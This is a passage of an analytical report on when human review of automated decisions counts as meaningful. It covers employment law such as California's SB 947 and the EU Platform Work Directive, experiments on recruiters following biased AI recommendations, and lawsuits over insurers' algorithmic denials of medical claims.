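In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain automated decisions that used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". The lower court had already found that Ola's system deducted money from drivers for invalid trips without human involvement.

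In the Uber ruling, the appeal court held the gaps in the evidence about the company's reviewers against Uber. This helps anyone challenging a decision, because the company holds nearly all of that evidence. A driver cannot know how long an investigator spent on a file or what the investigator was trained to notice. If a court accepts the company's description unless the driver can disprove it, the driver will usually lose.

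### Two hundred rejections in two hours

Suppose an employer's software rejects 200 job applicants, and a recruiter has two hours to review them before the rejection emails go out. That gives her 36 seconds per applicant. Her screen shows each applicant's score and a link to their CV, and she can move anyone to the interview list.

The reviewer appears to have the authority to change the result. But if a manager must approve each reinstatement, the manager holds that authority and may never see the files the reviewer left alone.

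Access to the facts is a more serious problem. At 240 words a minute, she would need 3 minutes and 20 seconds to read an 800-word CV, or about 11 hours for all 200. In 36 seconds she could read about 144 words, but she would have no time left to open the file or think about it. She has access to the CVs but can't have considered them all, so the review as a whole would probably fail the European, UK and Californian tests, even if she is an excellent recruiter.

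Rejections that rest on one easily checked fact are an exception. If the job requires a nursing licence and the software found none, 36 seconds may be enough for a reviewer to look for one. The time a review needs depends on the reason for the rejection, which is a good argument against a fixed legal minimum.

The two hours have little to do with whether she can interpret the scores. An investigator could ask her what a score of 41 measures and what it leaves out. If the software matches text the way Jobindex's does, she should know that an applicant with the right experience may get a low score for describing it in unusual words.

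The pressure to agree may come from the form she fills in. If a reinstatement requires a written reason and a confirmation requires one click, disagreeing takes time she doesn't have. Colorado's August draft required a written justification for either result, which removes the imbalance. But a 20-second note on every file would take more than half of her 36 seconds.

She could instead spend 12 seconds on each of 170 files and nearly three minutes on each of the other 30. This might be a sensible use of two hours, but under the UK draft the 170 rejections would probably still count as solely automated. If she reviewed files only on request, and 10 of the 200 applicants asked, she could give each of them 12 minutes.

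The employer's records could settle much of this.

| Condition | Evidence that the review was meaningful | Evidence that it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Applicants she reinstated got interviews without further approval | A manager routinely blocked her changes |
| Facts | Logs show that she opened the CVs, and her notes cite details from them | She confirmed rejections without opening the CVs |
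| Interpretation | She can explain sample scores and their limits | Her training covered only which buttons to press |
| Time | Timestamps show longer reviews for longer or harder files | Timestamps show 200 confirmations in ten minutes |
| Freedom from pressure | Agreement and disagreement require the same paperwork | Managers set targets for agreement or told staff to trust the score |

The Colorado Department of Law included several of these items in its August draft. An employer would have had to record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the timestamps, the result and the reasons for it, and the primary evidence "available to the reviewer". A record of the available evidence would not show whether the reviewer opened it. A log of opened documents would be better evidence, but a reviewer can open a CV without reading it, so it is easier to use records to show that a review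 was not meaningful than to show that it was.

Colorado employers may also need such records to rebut the presumption that a score influenced a decision. In the recruitment newsletter article *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, Staney (2026) interprets the adopted rules to mean that how much time the decision-maker had also matters. If he is right, allowing only two hours to review 200 files would count against the employer, even though the statute sets no minimum time.

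### Does a proper procedure make a good review?

A recruiter could satisfy all five conditions and still miss every wrong rejection. She might spend ten minutes on each CV and agree with the score because she trusts the software. Her review would still pass the legal tests, since none of them measures how many errors she catches. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. This happens when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

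Colorado's August draft treated a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that the review was meaningful. According to Legal 500, the October hearing raised the question of whether to focus on a review's independence and quality or on whether it changes the outcome.

The outcome of a single review is poor evidence of its quality. A reviewer who confirms a correct rejection after a careful reading has done the job properly, and reversing it would have been a false override. If regulators took reversals as proof of quality, an employer could produce that proof by reversing a few rejections at random.

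The main argument for procedural tests is that courts can apply them. The Amsterdam judges could ask who Uber's investigators were and what they knew. To calculate a detection rate, they would have needed to know which of the team's fraud findings were wrong. Errors are even harder to identify in hiring and lending because of the selective labels problem. Procedural tests also protect a rejected applicant's interest in having someone consider her case. A high detection rate across thousands of files doesn't show that anyone did.

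These are good reasons for a court to examine only procedure when one person complains, but weaker reasons for a regulator to do so when it inspects a whole review programme. The regulator could ask an employer to test its recruiters on files with known errors, without deciding whether any particular applicant deserved the job. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, which offers some basis for asking about results, but the act sets no minimum detection rate.

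## Which employment decisions need a human, and do managers and recruiters catch errors?

The newest employment-specific laws require human involvement when someone is about to lose a job, but leave most job applicants to the general rules on automated decisions. The main studies of whether people correct such systems are about hiring, though, and most are discouraging. People tend to follow biased recommendations, and managers who overruled a fairly good job test hired worse people on average.

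### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, effective 1 July 2027. The law covers software that assists or replaces human judgment by turning data into a score, classification or recommendation. According to National Law Review, this could include productivity scores, attendance analytics and customer-rating systems.

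Under the act, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not "rely solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must have a human corroborate the decision. If the human can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision. The employee must also receive a separate written notice that the employer relied primarily on software and that a human confirmed the output. The employee can then ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

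The act defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". Suppose a warehouse system scores every worker's speed and lists the slowest for dismissal. A manager who dismisses everyone on the list without checking anything else relies solely on the software. A second manager, who starts from the list but checks each person's shift records and talks to their supervisor, probably relies primarily on the software but corroborates its output. A third decides to dismiss someone after repeated complaints, then notices that the worker is also on the list. That employer may not have relied primarily on the score, in which case the act requires neither corroboration nor a notice to the worker.

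Fisher Phillips complained in *California set to restrict AI use in the workplace* that nobody could tell "solely" from "primarily" in similar wording in this bill's vetoed predecessor. The line between primary and lesser reliance will probably cause more trouble. An employer needs a human whether it relies on a score solely or primarily, but these duties don't apply if it relies on the score less than that. "Primarily" could mean that the score outweighed everything else, or that the employer would never have acted without it. If a low score triggers an investigation that finds real misconduct, the second meaning covers the dismissal and the first may not. National Law Review expects that the courts will have to settle which meaning applies.

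The employer carries much of the risk of this uncertainty. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The clause is untidily drafted, as it first mentions only a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the rest of the act no longer covers deactivation. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed deactivation from the bill and changed "worker" to "employee". An employer who argued from the clause's opening words that the burden of proof doesn't shift in dismissal cases would have a weak argument, since the same clause goes on to mention termination.

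A more serious weakness is the loose standard for corroboration. The human may use the data behind the output "or" other relevant information, such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. A legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), describes a company whose cameras in delivery vans penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. The text seems to let a supervisor corroborate such an incident by finding it in the system's list, without watching the video that would show the other driver was at fault.

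Earlier wording required more. The June version of SB 947 required an "independent investigation", and the 2025 bill required the reviewer to compile and consider any other relevant information. But SB 947 forbids an employer to use an output that its reviewer has found to be wrong, and the 2025 bill did not.

The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the act. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and prosecutors can also seek damages. The act gives employees no right to sue, but National Law Review predicts that some will try through a separate California statute that lets workers pursue labour code penalties. A union contract can waive the rules if it provides other protection.

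### Why California left applicants out

The final version of SB 7, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would not have required human review of decisions about job applicants. The enrolled text, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), would have required a human reviewer only for discipline, termination and deactivation. Employers would have had to tell applicants that they used software in hiring decisions, but could have done so in an automatic email reply.

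In his veto message, which the Assembly committee quotes, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools and to the bill's limits on using customer ratings. According to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025), Newsom also thought California's forthcoming privacy regulations "partially covered" some of these uses. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote both bills, then dropped the notice to applicants and the notices employers would have had to give staff before using a system.

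The privacy regulations fill only part of the gap, because they don't cover smaller businesses and may exempt many hiring decisions. A California job applicant rejected by software may therefore get no human review under either set of rules.

The debate over SB 947 was also mostly about people who already had jobs. Supporters cited a ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers said they used AI for decisions such as raises and layoffs. Of those, 20% (about 12% of all managers surveyed) let it make final decisions without human input. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that the bill regulated low-risk uses and was not tailored to dismissals based solely on automation. The final text partly addresses that complaint by covering only discipline and dismissal, but its second tier still applies well beyond decisions that rely solely on automation.

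### Suspended by an app

SB 947 protects employees, so it generally leaves out drivers and couriers who work through apps as independent contractors. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers such workers whether or not they count as employees. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. This is stricter than California's rule in one respect, because it applies no matter how heavily the platform relied on software.

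The directive doesn't describe what that human must do before deciding. It requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. It also protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. But these protections apply to the people in charge of oversight and evaluation, and a platform could assign someone else to sign the suspensions.

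Article 11 also requires the platform to give written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect. The worker can request a review, and the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks. These rights apply even if a human approved the decision, as long as software made or supported it.

However, the deadline for correcting a decision can pass before the deadline for replying to a request for review. A platform must correct a decision that violates the worker's rights within two weeks of taking it. If a platform wrongly suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March, it may reply as late as 24 March, although it should have corrected the mistake by 15 March. If correction is no longer possible, the platform owes her compensation.

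There is little evidence on how often platforms suspend the wrong person. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them. The platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed. These figures rely on the workers' own accounts and may leave out innocent workers whom the platforms never cleared. Still, if about half of such suspensions are mistakes, having a competent person look into each case first could prevent a lot of lost income.

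Most of Europe's platform workers can't yet use these rights. EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but only four met the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to a Hungarian report on the same findings, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (444.hu, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and a few already had laws that met parts of the directive. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to *EU* (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

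The European Commission can sue governments that miss the directive's deadline, and the court could eventually fine them. But a directive binds governments, so a courier in Berlin generally can't enforce it against a private company until Germany passes its own law. Until then, she has to rely on the GDPR, as the Uber and Ola drivers did in Amsterdam.

### The red pile

Most employers who gave evidence to the UK regulator, the ICO, believed that people made their recruitment decisions, because hiring managers reviewed applicants' scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually chose who went forward. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers. The employers could not consistently show what they did to stop managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

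An ICO case study describes a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores and can open every candidate's answers. She reads the green candidates first, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated because, although she made them herself, they were decided by the score.

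The ICO says employers must either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or admit that some decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. It also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals said they automated rejections entirely. The survey doesn't show how many applicants those employers rejected, or at what stage.

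If the software wrongly rates a candidate green, the interview will probably expose the mistake, even if the manager hasn't read the file closely. But a manager who doesn't open red files won't catch any wrongful rejections, however good her judgment is.

### Would she notice if she did look?

Two experiments tested what happens when people do consider the candidates but receive skewed advice. The first was run by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, and reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a generic system that discriminated, and others used one that the researchers had made fair. The researchers then held interviews and workshops.

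The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination when the system was biased. The fair system led to choices with less gender bias, but the participants' own prejudices still affected the results. In the interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

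"As likely to follow" compares two groups of people, so the result would be the same whether both groups had rejected a fifth of the advice or half of it. This comparison matters more than the overall rate. Suppose a biased system compares an equally good man and woman 100 times and recommends the man 70 times. If the overseers accept 80% of its recommendations whichever person it picks, they choose the man in 56 of those 70 cases and in 6 of the 30 cases where it recommended the woman, for a total of 62 out of 100.

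The bias has shrunk from 70 to 62 without anyone detecting it. Reversing a random fifth of the recommendations would have the same effect. Overseers who detected bias would reject biased recommendations more often than sound ones, and the JRC found no sign that they did. An employer could therefore have a respectable override rate and still pass most of a system's bias on to applicants.

In the second experiment, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI. The résumés were of comparable quality, and names and affinity group memberships indicated whether a candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The researchers controlled the AI's recommendations, making it favour one group strongly, favour one mildly, or show no preference.

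Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, the participants chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they did too, selecting the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time (*BiasLab*, 2026). That figure is the peak, not the average. Some participants followed the biased advice even though they thought it was poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the screening made participants 13% more likely to pick candidates who went against the stereotype.

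The bias in the simulation was plausible. *BiasLab* describes earlier work by Wilson and Caliskan, who tested real language models on résumés and found that the models favoured names associated with White people in 85% of cases. The simulation's participants were a weaker point, because they were recruited online and were not professional recruiters with a company's money at stake. But the JRC's professionals were no better at resisting bias, so it is hard to attribute the result to the participants' lack of professional experience.

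Each of these choices can fairly be defended on its own, because following the AI's suggestion is reasonable when the candidates are equally good. The bias appears only when the choices are added up, so an employer that wants to catch it has to count results across many shortlists.

Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". More experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced ones. People who check a system may therefore become worse at spotting its remaining errors as it improves.

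### Recruiters who searched for themselves

The most encouraging evidence comes from Jobindex, a Danish job portal whose recruiters can use or ignore a software-generated list of recommended candidates. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 jobs that its recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. They compared the candidates on the software's lists with those recruiters found by searching manually and those recruiters found after first looking at the software's list. They measured fairness by whether men and women with relevant qualifications had similar chances of selection.

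The recruiters' own lists were fairer than the software's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves. Fairness also improved as recruiters deliberated more, so the candidates they looked at closely and contacted were a more balanced group than those who only appeared on their screens.

This looks like the opposite of the JRC's result, but the recruiters had a different task. The JRC's participants could accept or reject a recommendation, while Jobindex's recruiters could enter their own search terms and find people the software had never suggested. Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender, which gives recruiters fewer opportunities to discriminate against women, though other details in a CV may reveal a candidate's gender. The Washington experiment deliberately included names.

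The Danish data can't fully separate the software's effect from differences between jobs, because recruiters decided for each job whether to look at the recommendations, often based on how hard the job seemed or which industry it was in. If they consulted the software more often in fields where balanced lists are easy to produce, the combination of recruiter and software would look fairer even if it had no effect. Comparing only qualified candidates reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

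A fair list can still contain the wrong candidates, and without data on who got the job, the study can't show whether the recruiters found good candidates whom the software had missed. Balancing the list doesn't guarantee balanced choices either. Kaya and Bogers cite an earlier experiment in which people chose from AI-generated lists with equal numbers of men and women. Gender bias fell in some professions but persisted in others where the people choosing had strong preferences.

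Jobindex's figures also show that recruiters see only a small part of the candidate pool. The database holds more than 180,000 CVs. For an average job, a recruiter saw about 106 of them in lists, clicked on 24 and contacted 23. Most of the other people were presumably unsuitable, and they hadn't applied for the job, so nobody rejected them in the legal sense. But the search engine or recommendation software selected the 106, and a recruiter can't correct the omission of a candidate she never sees.

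### Managers who knew better than the test

The studies discussed so far are mostly about people who trusted software too much, but *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines managers who trusted it too little. It uses data from 15 firms that hired low-skilled service workers and introduced an online job test. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red by predicted job performance. Managers saw the rating but could hire whom they liked.

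Introducing the test led to hires who stayed about 15% longer, which matters in jobs where many people leave within months. The economists then looked at how often managers made exceptions by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something the test had missed, those who made the most should have had the best results.

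The lack of outcomes for rejected applicants, known as the selective labels problem, could easily have undermined this study. But some green applicants whom managers had passed over were hired by the same firm later, and they stayed longer than the yellow applicants whom the managers had chosen over them. The comparison is limited because applicants who were still available and willing later may have been unusual, but it supports the same conclusion.

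The economists found no evidence that the managers were giving up tenure in return for workers who were better in other respects. That matters because a fast worker who leaves after four months might be worth more than a slow one who stays for a year. The evidence is limited because the firms did not assign managers to exceptions at random, so managers who override a lot may differ in other ways, such as by running branches that are unpleasant to work in.

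The study's result is an average over good and bad overrides. Even if the study is right, some managers probably did spot an excellent yellow applicant, but the bad overrides outweighed the good ones. In terms of detection and false override rates, the managers changed too many right outputs for each wrong one they fixed.

This casts doubt on the common view that human discretion is a safeguard. Colorado's August draft treated a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review, but at these 15 firms more reversals were associated with worse hiring. The JRC and Washington experiments don't contradict this. People in those experiments followed bad advice and managers at the 15 firms rejected good advice, so both groups were bad at telling which recommendations to trust.

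### Does the law put the human where the errors are?

The rules for work are strictest where a person already has something to lose.

| Decision | California's SB 947 | EU Platform Work Directive | UK GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an applicant on a low score | No human required | The platform must explain its recruitment software beforehand, but no human required | Human intervention on request, if nobody was meaningfully involved |
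| Suspending a self-employed courier | Generally outside the act | A human must decide, and the courier can ask for a review | Human intervention on request, if nobody was meaningfully involved |
| Dismissing a warehouse employee | A human must corroborate the output if the employer primarily relied on it | Does not apply | Human intervention on request, if nobody was meaningfully involved |

None of the four main studies tested people who review dismissals, so there is no direct evidence that California's corroborating human will catch many errors. But there are good reasons to expect reviewers to catch more errors in dismissals than in hiring. A dismissal usually depends on something that happened. A reviewer can check whether the van driver cut in on someone by watching the video, asking the driver and looking at the rota. A hiring score is a guess about the future, and a recruiter who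 disagrees with it can often only guess too. The person facing dismissal also knows about it and can supply missing facts, whereas an applicant may not know that software scored her.

Dismissals are also much rarer than rejections. A company might consider 50 dismissals a year and reject 9,800 job applicants. Reviewing each dismissal for an hour would take 50 hours, while reviewing each rejected application for five minutes would take more than 800, and five minutes may only be enough to agree with the score. If the company can do only one of these, the dismissals are the better choice, because each mistake takes away a job someone already has and the reviewer has a real chance of finding it.

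This supports California's decision to require human involvement before a dismissal, but it doesn't justify leaving applicants unprotected. The ICO's evidence suggests that wrongful rejections go unexamined at the first screening, and the experiments suggest that a recruiter who confirms scores one at a time would miss much of the bias even if she examined those rejections. Requiring a recruiter to confirm every rejection would therefore take a lot of time and change little. Comparing shortlisting rates between groups would take less time, as would having someone read a sample of the low-scoring files without seeing the scores.

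Notifying applicants would also help, although Newsom regarded it as a burden. A rejected applicant who knows that software read her CV can at least point out that it got the dates wrong. The UK gives her that chance if the employer admits that its process is automated, but many of the employers who spoke to the regulator did not. California's legislature passed a bill that would have required employers to tell her, which they could have done with one sentence in an automatic email.

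## Who must review an algorithm's refusal to pay for medical care?

US health insurance law specifies more precisely than employment law when a human must be involved. Software may generally approve payment for care on its own, but a clinician must make or review any refusal on medical grounds. In two of the best-known lawsuits over such refusals, the insurers did have doctors in that role, so the dispute is about what the doctors did.

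### From the doctor's request to the refusal letter

Prior authorisation is an insurer's decision, made before treatment, on whether to pay for it. It is one part of utilisation review, in which insurers also decide whether to keep paying for ongoing care and whether to pay for care already given.

Suppose a hospital doctor wants to send a patient with a broken hip to a skilled nursing facility. The doctor's office submits the diagnosis, the service requested and the supporting notes. The insurer's software compares the request with medical criteria, such as a need for daily skilled nursing, and can approve it at once if everything matches. If something doesn't match, a nurse or therapist reads the notes, asks for any missing documents, and either approves the request or passes it to a physician. If the physician denies it, the patient gets a letter explaining why and how to appeal.

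Insurers usually approve a nursing home stay for a limited period, then check whether the patient still needs to be there. A predicted length of stay matters most at this check, which is when Frances Walter, the Wisconsin patient with the shattered shoulder, lost her coverage.

### Why software may approve but not refuse

An insurer has a financial reason to look for wrong approvals because they cost it money. Wrong refusals save it money and harm patients, so requiring a clinician to review only refusals adds a check on the mistakes the insurer has no financial reason to look for.

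Reviewing only refusals also saves work. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full and refused 4.1 million (7.7%) at least in part. If each review took ten minutes, clinicians would need about 8.8 million hours to review every request but only about 680,000 to review the refusals.

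Federal regulations require the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans to judge medical necessity from each patient's circumstances, including medical history, the treating physician's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other appropriate health professional with relevant expertise must review the decision before an insurer refuses all or part of a request on medical grounds. Covering partial refusals matters because an insurer can appear to approve care while refusing some of it, for example by allowing 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions.

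In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told insurers how these rules apply to algorithms. An insurer may use software to help predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing home, but it cannot end the care based on the prediction alone. It must reassess the patient first.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, made the division of roles between software and clinicians explicit for state-regulated insurers. Several states passed similar laws in 2025.

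| State law | In force | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A competent clinician must decide, after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse determination, "wholly or partly" |
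| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care, or rely only on group data |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | An AI algorithm may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Mid-2026 | A medical director must review each medical-necessity denial individually, using independent judgment |

These differences in wording matter when a doctor signs a refusal without opening the file. Arizona's rule clearly forbids this. In Nebraska, the insurer could argue that the signature was a second basis for the decision. The word "solely" creates the same weakness in California's law on dismissals. Neither SB 1120 nor the federal rules set a minimum time for the review.

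State laws also leave out many patients. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, apart from licensing and solvency rules, and state insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that fund their own health plans. SB 1120 would therefore probably not have helped a patient in Walter's position, even in California.

### Three hundred thousand refusals in a hundred hours

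In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, according to internal documents. One doctor refused about 60,000 requests in a single month.

Cigna's system, PxDx, checks bills for care that patients have already received. According to Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023), an algorithm flags tests and procedures that don't match the diagnoses Cigna accepts for them, and company doctors then sign off the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 refusals took ten seconds (Becker's, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*).

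At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals took 100 hours, which is too little time for the doctors to have read the patients' files. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", according to ProPublica, and said that it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. This defence has some merit, because if a bill simply lacks a code from a list, a doctor who looks at it for five minutes may have nothing to add. But whoever drew up the list made a medical judgment, and it will be wrong for some patients. A patient may have had a good reason for a test that the diagnosis code didn't express, and only a person who opens the file or calls the treating doctor could discover it.

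The 1.2-second figure comes from journalists' reporting on internal records, and no trial has tested it. In the lawsuit that followed, the plaintiffs allege in the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna argued in its *Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that PxDx had not denied the claims of two of the plaintiffs.

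In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed part of the Cigna case. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition survived because Cigna's own requirements called for a human doctor to evaluate whether care was needed. Six people were suing in 2025, but the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, names two plaintiffs and requests more time before the court considers whether they can represent other patients.

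### UnitedHealth and the date of the next review

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 over nH Predict, the tool that estimated Walter's stay, though Walter had a different insurer. *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) summarizes their allegations that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of physicians, made employees follow it by threatening to fire them, and issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal. The judge assumed these allegations were true when deciding whether the case could continue, as courts do at that stage, so the opinion doesn't establish any of them.

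UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a very different account. NaviHealth, the subsidiary that runs the reviews, employs about 2,000 nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals as care coordinators. They can approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 physicians reviews the patient's clinical information and decides, without relying on nH Predict. New physicians get eight to twelve weeks of training.

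If this is accurate, the process has the structure that the federal rules require. But headcounts and training don't show how long a physician spends on a refusal, and the tool could still affect the outcome without any physician seeing its estimate. The company says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to check whether a patient still qualifies, but that they set the final schedule using their clinical judgment.

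Each check is another chance to end cover. If a patient who still needs care faces a 10% risk of a wrong refusal at every check, four independent checks during her stay raise that risk to about 34%. A tool that predicts short stays could therefore increase wrongful refusals by bringing the checks forward, even if the physicians were no less careful. UnitedHealth points out that Medicare requires nursing homes to reassess patients periodically, so some checks would happen anyway.

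Two other pieces of evidence count against the company's account, but neither is conclusive. In Walter's case, a NaviHealth physician had cited the estimate, which suggests that the estimates reached at least one decision-maker. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), a March ruling on which documents UnitedHealth must hand over, cites a Senate investigation that found that the company's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict. The increase doesn't show whether the tool caused the extra denials or how many of them were wrong.

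The same order left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on the tool's design goals, the company's internal AI review board, and the evaluation and pay of the staff who recommend care, but not the tool's source code. The pay and evaluation records may be the most useful because they could show whether staff were free to disagree with the tool's estimate.

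Only two of the original seven claims remain, both based on the insurance contract. UnitedHealth promised in its documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions, and the court will examine whether it kept that promise. The Cigna case also depends partly on the insurer's commitments. An insurer that never promised a human decision might be harder to sue, regardless of what its doctors did.

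A decision is some way off, as the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence concerning premiums (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, 2026).

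### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Public Medicare has traditionally required prior authorisation for few services. In January 2026 CMS began testing wider use in six states under the WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) programme. Private companies use AI to screen requests for 13 services, including certain skin substitutes and pain procedures. A qualified clinician must review every denial.

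The launch illustrated the one-sided rule. EFF, a digital rights group critical of the programme, sued CMS and obtained records showing that Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, had warned CMS beforehand that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. This may have led Medicare to pay for some unnecessary procedures, but refusing every request would have left patients without treatment.

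Early results from Texas suggest that clinicians there reviewed requests rather than just signing off on the first decision. About 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after physician review, according to Washington Post figures in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first, or 58%. They may have corrected many mistakes, the first screen may have referred anything doubtful to them, or the requesting doctors may have sent better documents before the physician review. In each case, some patients waited longer for care that Medicare then agreed to cover.

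Results elsewhere look worse. EFF's records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, which handles Washington State, denied more requests than it approved, and CMS required it to submit a plan to correct its performance. One request in the programme went unanswered for 83 days, against a target of 72 hours. None of these figures measures how many denials were wrong, and CMS has not released comprehensive data, according to a House Democrats' letter quoted in Becker's article *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

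The strongest criticism is that the companies receive a share of the savings from care that Medicare doesn't pay for. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that CMS believes this doesn't encourage denials, since the agency monitors them and can cut a company's payments or remove it from the programme. EFF replies that poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%.

A company also earns nothing from a denial that is reversed on appeal, but this would be a weak deterrent if appeals stayed rare. KFF found that providers appealed 6.4% of the 2022 denials for services that already needed prior authorisation in public Medicare, and won 28.7% of those appeals. At those rates, a company would lose its payment on fewer than 2 denials in 100. The clinician who reviews denials therefore works for a company that benefits from confirming them, which is a good reason for CMS to have an independent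 reviewer check a sample.

### What successful appeals do and don't reveal

In 2024, patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage insurers' prior authorisation denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. As with the federal inspector's figures on nursing-home admissions, the reversal rate doesn't show the error rate for all denials, because most were never appealed.

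Out of 1,000 denials, those rates give the following picture.

| What happened | Denials |
|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 93 |
| Appealed and upheld | 22 |
| Never appealed | 885 |

If every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, the error rate is 9.3% if all 885 uncontested denials were right and 97.8% if all of them were wrong. With *a* as the share of denials appealed and *r* as the share of appeals that succeed, the general rule is that the error rate lies between

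*a* × *r* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*).

These two limits differ by 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher reversal rate raises both limits but doesn't narrow the range between them.

Even the lower limit may be too high. As KFF notes, an appeal may succeed because it supplies a document missing from the first request. If that explains half of the 93 reversals, and the insurer was right to refuse on the papers it had, the lower limit falls to about 4.7%. The patient may still have needed the care, so whether those denials count as errors depends on whether they are judged by the file or by the patient's condition. The upper limit could also be higher, since some of the 22 upheld denials may have been wrong.

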